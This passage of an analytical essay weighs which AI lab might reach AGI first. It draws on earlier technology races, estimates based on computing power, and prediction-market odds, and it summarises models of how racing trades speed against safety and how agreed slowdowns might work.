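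| The transformer, 2017 | Google | Large incumbent | No |

Start-ups win only one race in this count, and every new winner is a large company. Digital's index and Google's transformer were very early technical steps that other firms turned into the products people switched to. Nokia and Nissan came first quite late, when they reached a mass market before anyone else. Start-ups did best between these two stages, with the first product good enough to displace the old one.

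If AI follows the same pattern, one developer could be first to demonstrate AGI in a laboratory and another first to transform the economy with it. But six races are a very small sample, and OpenAI was a start-up when it took two later technical steps, GPT-3 and o1.

### Three ways to read the record

A forecaster who always backed the contender with the most money would have been wrong in all six races in the first table. In the second table, the same forecaster would have been right about Digital and Google, and about Nokia if we count only phone research.

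Another reading is that stakes decide who gets there first. This predicts the right kind of firm four times in the first table and once in the second. But it doesn't predict which start-up will succeed, since Fisker and Better Place had as much to lose as Tesla. It also wrongly favors Palm over Apple and Uber over Waymo.

A third reading is that a contender needs a minimum of resources, and that stakes and execution determine who comes first among those that have it. The minimum was often low compared with what large rivals could afford. Google had raised about $26 million when it won in web search, but it spent more than $1 billion on driverless cars before coming first there.

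This reading fits all six races, but partly because it is vague. We can always explain a poor firm's win by assuming that the minimum resources needed were low, and a rich firm's loss by assuming that it executed badly. In driverless cars, Uber and Tesla had enough money and more at stake than Alphabet, so the reading fits only if we blame execution for their falling behind.

A forecaster can make this interpretation testable by stating the minimum in advance. They might predict, for example, that no lab with less than a quarter of the leader's computing power will reach AGI first. If Safe Superintelligence got there first, that would probably refute the prediction.

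### Counting the firms that lost

These six races are famous partly because outsiders won them. No incumbent appears in the first table, although incumbents introduced 74% of the postwar innovations that Chandy and Tellis studied. If incumbents won two races in three, they would have about a 1 in 700 chance of winning none of six randomly chosen races. So either these six are an unusual selection or the figures for household and office products don't apply to them.

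The winners are also weak evidence of a typical contender's chances, so the next table counts the main firms that tried, using the milestones in the first table. It counts Cruise as part of GM, and Argo AI as a single entry for Ford and Volkswagen.

| Race | Start-ups that tried | Start-ups that won | Established firms that tried | Established firms that won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
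| Web search | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Smartphones | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Driverless cars | 6 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Orbital rockets | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Language models | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 4 (15%) | 27 | 2 (7%) |

The list of start-ups is much less complete than the list of established firms, because a large company's failed project usually leaves a trace and a failed start-up may leave none. This could explain why start-ups seem to have had twice the established firms' chance of success. If there was one forgotten failure for every failed start-up in the table, the start-ups' success rate falls to 8%, about the same as the established firms'. With four forgotten failures for each one in the table, it falls to 3.5%. With the alternative milestones and the same contenders, the success rate is 4% for start-ups and 19% for established firms, even with no forgotten failures.

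Success also makes a firm's stakes look higher. People retell how close Tesla and SpaceX came to bankruptcy because both survived, but few tell the story of Coda, which went bankrupt.

Six races could not separate causes that tend to occur together, even with perfect records. The winning start-ups had a lot at stake, but they were also young, had no old product to protect and put most of their effort into one project. Any of these might explain their success. The races aren't fully independent either, since Elon Musk led two of the winners and Google's founders controlled two others. If a coin toss decided whether a start-up won each race, start-ups would win at least four of the six about a third of the time.

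### What computing power would predict

This calculation illustrates how much a forecast for AI depends on its assumptions, and is not itself a forecast. Suppose that one of the five labs in Epoch AI's estimates will reach transformative AI first, and that each lab's chance is proportional to the computing power it was using in December 2025. OpenAI had 1.74 million of the five labs' 6.13 million H100-equivalents, so its chance would be 28%.

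The last column accounts for stakes by doubling the weight of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs without a parent company in another business. The other columns vary the exponent applied to each lab's computing power. With an exponent of 2, a lab with twice the computing power of another has four times the chance of being first.

| Lab | Exponent ½ | Exponent 1 | Exponent 2 | Exponent 1, stakes doubled |
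|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 24% | 28% | 36% | 38% |
| Google DeepMind | 23% | 26% | 30% | 17% |
| Anthropic | 20% | 19% | 17% | 26% |
| Meta | 18% | 16% | 12% | 11% |
| SpaceXAI | 14% | 10% | 5% | 7% |

The exponent depends on the kind of race. In Reinganum's model, where discovery is partly luck, a firm's chance of winning is its success rate divided by the total for all firms. An exponent of 1 is right if doubling computing power doubles the success rate, and a lower one if returns diminish. If progress is steady and predictable, the lab with slightly more computing power should nearly always win, which implies a very high exponent.

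According to one argument about AI labs, a threefold advantage in computing power doesn't matter, a tenfold advantage matters about as much as technical brilliance, and only a hundredfold advantage is crucial. OpenAI had less than three times as much computing power as SpaceXAI, so on this view the exponent is close to zero and the five labs start from equal positions.

Doubling the weight given to stakes cuts Google DeepMind's chance of being first by a third, but nobody has measured that factor of two. The count of contenders above happens to give about the same ratio, 15% to 7%, but the difference would disappear if the count missed one failed start-up for every failure it included.

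The computing estimates are uncertain too. With an exponent of 1, Google DeepMind's chance of being first ranges from 18% to 36% when only its own computing estimate varies across its 90% interval. If Google gave DeepMind all the chips it owned instead of renting many of them out, that chance would be 52%.

The calculation also leaves out governments, Chinese labs, and companies that haven't been founded yet. It assumes that the December 2025 shares will still hold when somebody reaches the milestone, which could be years later.

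### What forecasters expect

Around November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) gave Alphabet a 35.2% chance of developing AGI first, OpenAI 21.5% and Anthropic 17.7%. By June 2026, Anthropic had risen to 26.4% and overtaken OpenAI, while Alphabet had fallen only slightly, to 33.1%. Alphabet's figure is higher than its share of computing power in the illustration, perhaps because forecasters expect it to use more of its wealth if it falls behind.

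The case for Alphabet is stronger if AGI is far away, because a company with a large profitable business can survive several failed models, as Gary Marcus argued about Google. If AGI is close, the case for Anthropic or OpenAI is stronger, because a lab that is ahead today has less time to lose its lead. Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, granted that Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race" (Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). In 2026 Metaculus's central estimate for the first general AI system was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036, which is wide enough to support either case.

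Political influence is another possible advantage. In an online discussion in early 2025, one participant ranked xAI first in a list of contenders because Musk was close to the new US administration. By late 2026, xAI's best model was well behind the leaders, and its owner was renting a whole data center to Anthropic.

Nobody can yet check a forecast about AGI, but traders also bet on who will have the best model on a given date. Kubinec, in *Prediction markets*, describes how the odds moved during 2025 on Kalshi, an exchange for such bets. The market relied on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. OpenAI was the favorite when trading opened in November 2024, xAI briefly reached 35% in March, and Google passed 91% soon after releasing Gemini 3. On the play-money site Manifold, traders had also favored OpenAI in about April 2025, at 32% against Google's 17%, in *Who will lead the AGI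 race end of 2025?*

The favorites for 2026 changed just as much. The January odds below come from Solflare, and the June price comes from Struct.

| Question | Earlier forecast | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at the end of 2025 | OpenAI the favorite (November 2024) | Google above 91% after Gemini 3 |
| Best model at the end of June 2026 | Google 65% (December 2025) | Anthropic 85% (June 2026) |
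| Best AI at the end of 2026 | Google's Gemini 51%, xAI's Grok 24% (January 2026) | Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index in late November |

The last comparison is loose because the market may use a different measure from Artificial Analysis. Two or three misses don't prove the odds were bad, since a 65% favorite should lose about one time in three, but they show how quickly a lead in this industry can disappear. Kubinec also doubted the traders' judgment. In December 2025 they gave Anthropic a 36% chance of being bought by the end of 2026, and it went public instead.

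Forecasters can disagree widely even about a narrow question that will be settled within months. On Kalshi, traders can bet on which company will lead the coding section of LiveBench, a set of regularly changed test questions, on December 31, 2026. In August, the market price implied a nearly 60% chance that Anthropic would win. A panel of eight gave Anthropic 35.0% and OpenAI 36.7%, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Anthropic's model led by two points at the time. Seven of the eight panelists thought a new coding model from OpenAI was the most likely thing to change the result.

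### Where AI may differ from the older races

Unlike electric cars, AI systems now help build their successors. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly for this reason.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models what might happen next. Progress runs from 0, when AI automates the engineering of AI models, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At any moment:

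speed of progress = research productivity × √(computing power used for research)

Productivity rises tenfold between 0 and 1 because better models do better research, and each lab's computing power doubles every six months. A lab at full speed takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1, a figure Gan borrows from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second half only three.

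In this model, a lab that puts half as much computing power into research finishes in 22.1 months, just four months after the faster lab. But progress is so fast at the end that the slower lab is only about 44% of the way along the ability scale when the faster one finishes. The slower lab could make up the whole difference if its methods were about 40% more productive.

The square root is an assumption, but the delay doesn't depend much on it. If doubling the computing power doubled the speed, the same lab would finish 5.4 months late instead of 4.

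AI self-improvement could also reduce the advantage a lab gets from a mission that attracts staff. If AI does most of the research, a lab can do more of it by buying chips, so money may matter more late in the race than it does now.

Outsiders may not know which AI lab is ahead. Anyone could see whether SpaceX had landed a booster, but a lab that keeps its best model private could reach AGI months before forecasters find out. A lab's rank on a public leaderboard may therefore depend on its willingness to release models as well as its ability to build them.

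Computing power is also easier to rent than the equipment used in most older races. Tesla had to find money for a factory before it could make a mass-market car. An AI lab with enough money can lease a rival's finished data center, so its rank in resources can change within months.

Governments influenced several of the older races. NASA helped pay for SpaceX's cargo spacecraft, and California suspended Cruise's permits. In AI, US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend a leading model, Claude Fable 5, three days after announcing it on June 9, 2026, 商傳媒 reports. The model returned on July 1 with new safety filters that also caught some harmless coding requests.

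Government pressure on a company can also help it. During Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* estimated that the company would, in the best case, lose contracts worth about 10% of its business. But the publicity helped lift Anthropic's app from about 120th place in Apple's store to first. A government could also build AGI itself, but Metaculus forecasters gave only an 11% chance that the first developer would be part of a government project.

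### Speed, safety and agreed slowdowns

A lab's speed depends on how much of its resources it spends on safety, as well as on its total resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so the industry moves faster and the risk of catastrophe rises.

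When enough firms compete, they keep racing even if they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose, for example, that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it if there is no catastrophe, that a catastrophe costs every firm 150, and that the chance of a catastrophe is 50%. A firm certain to build AGI first would expect to lose 25, so it would prefer that nobody built it. But if a rival is going to build AGI anyway, a firm that stays out expects to lose 75. Joining the race is then the better choice, provided it doesn't add much to the risk.

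In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few, more resources can make AGI safer because firms spend part of the extra money on safety. Above a critical number of firms, more resources make AGI more dangerous. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the researchers work, adds that the model may explain why AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions. A rule that binds every firm reduces the pressure on each one to cut safety.

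These results come from a theoretical model, not measurements of real labs. They imply that a lab with a safety mission may be slower than a forecaster would expect from its computing power, even if the mission also helps it recruit.

Anthropic's recent decisions show the conflict. It is delaying its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a leading company can more easily raise the industry's standards, but admits that being ahead also speeds everyone up.

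A six-week delay might matter little early in the race, but near the end of Gan's scenario, when half of all progress happens in three months, it could easily keep a lab from finishing first.

Whether rivals slow down too therefore matters a great deal. The Chicago researchers expect that if one firm convincingly commits to slowing down, its competitors will too. In Gan's model, competitors only partly match the slowdown. Three labs that would take 18 months when racing would take 69 months under a common rule. Both numbers depend on the borrowed scenario, so the size of the difference is only illustrative.

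*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that risk a shared disaster whenever AI moves ahead of safety research. If the firms are level with each other, both will pause when AI is only a little ahead of safety research but race when it is far ahead. Gan notes that hidden capabilities make a pause harder to sustain, since neither firm can be sure that the other has stopped.

So far the companies have agreed on very little. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Gan points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. At the end of November, OpenAI joined Anthropic's call for a slower pace but gave no specific measures, according to AI Forecast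 Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

An agreement among American companies could also help a lab outside it reach the frontier first. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). He therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international deal. If China refused, he would have American labs resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.
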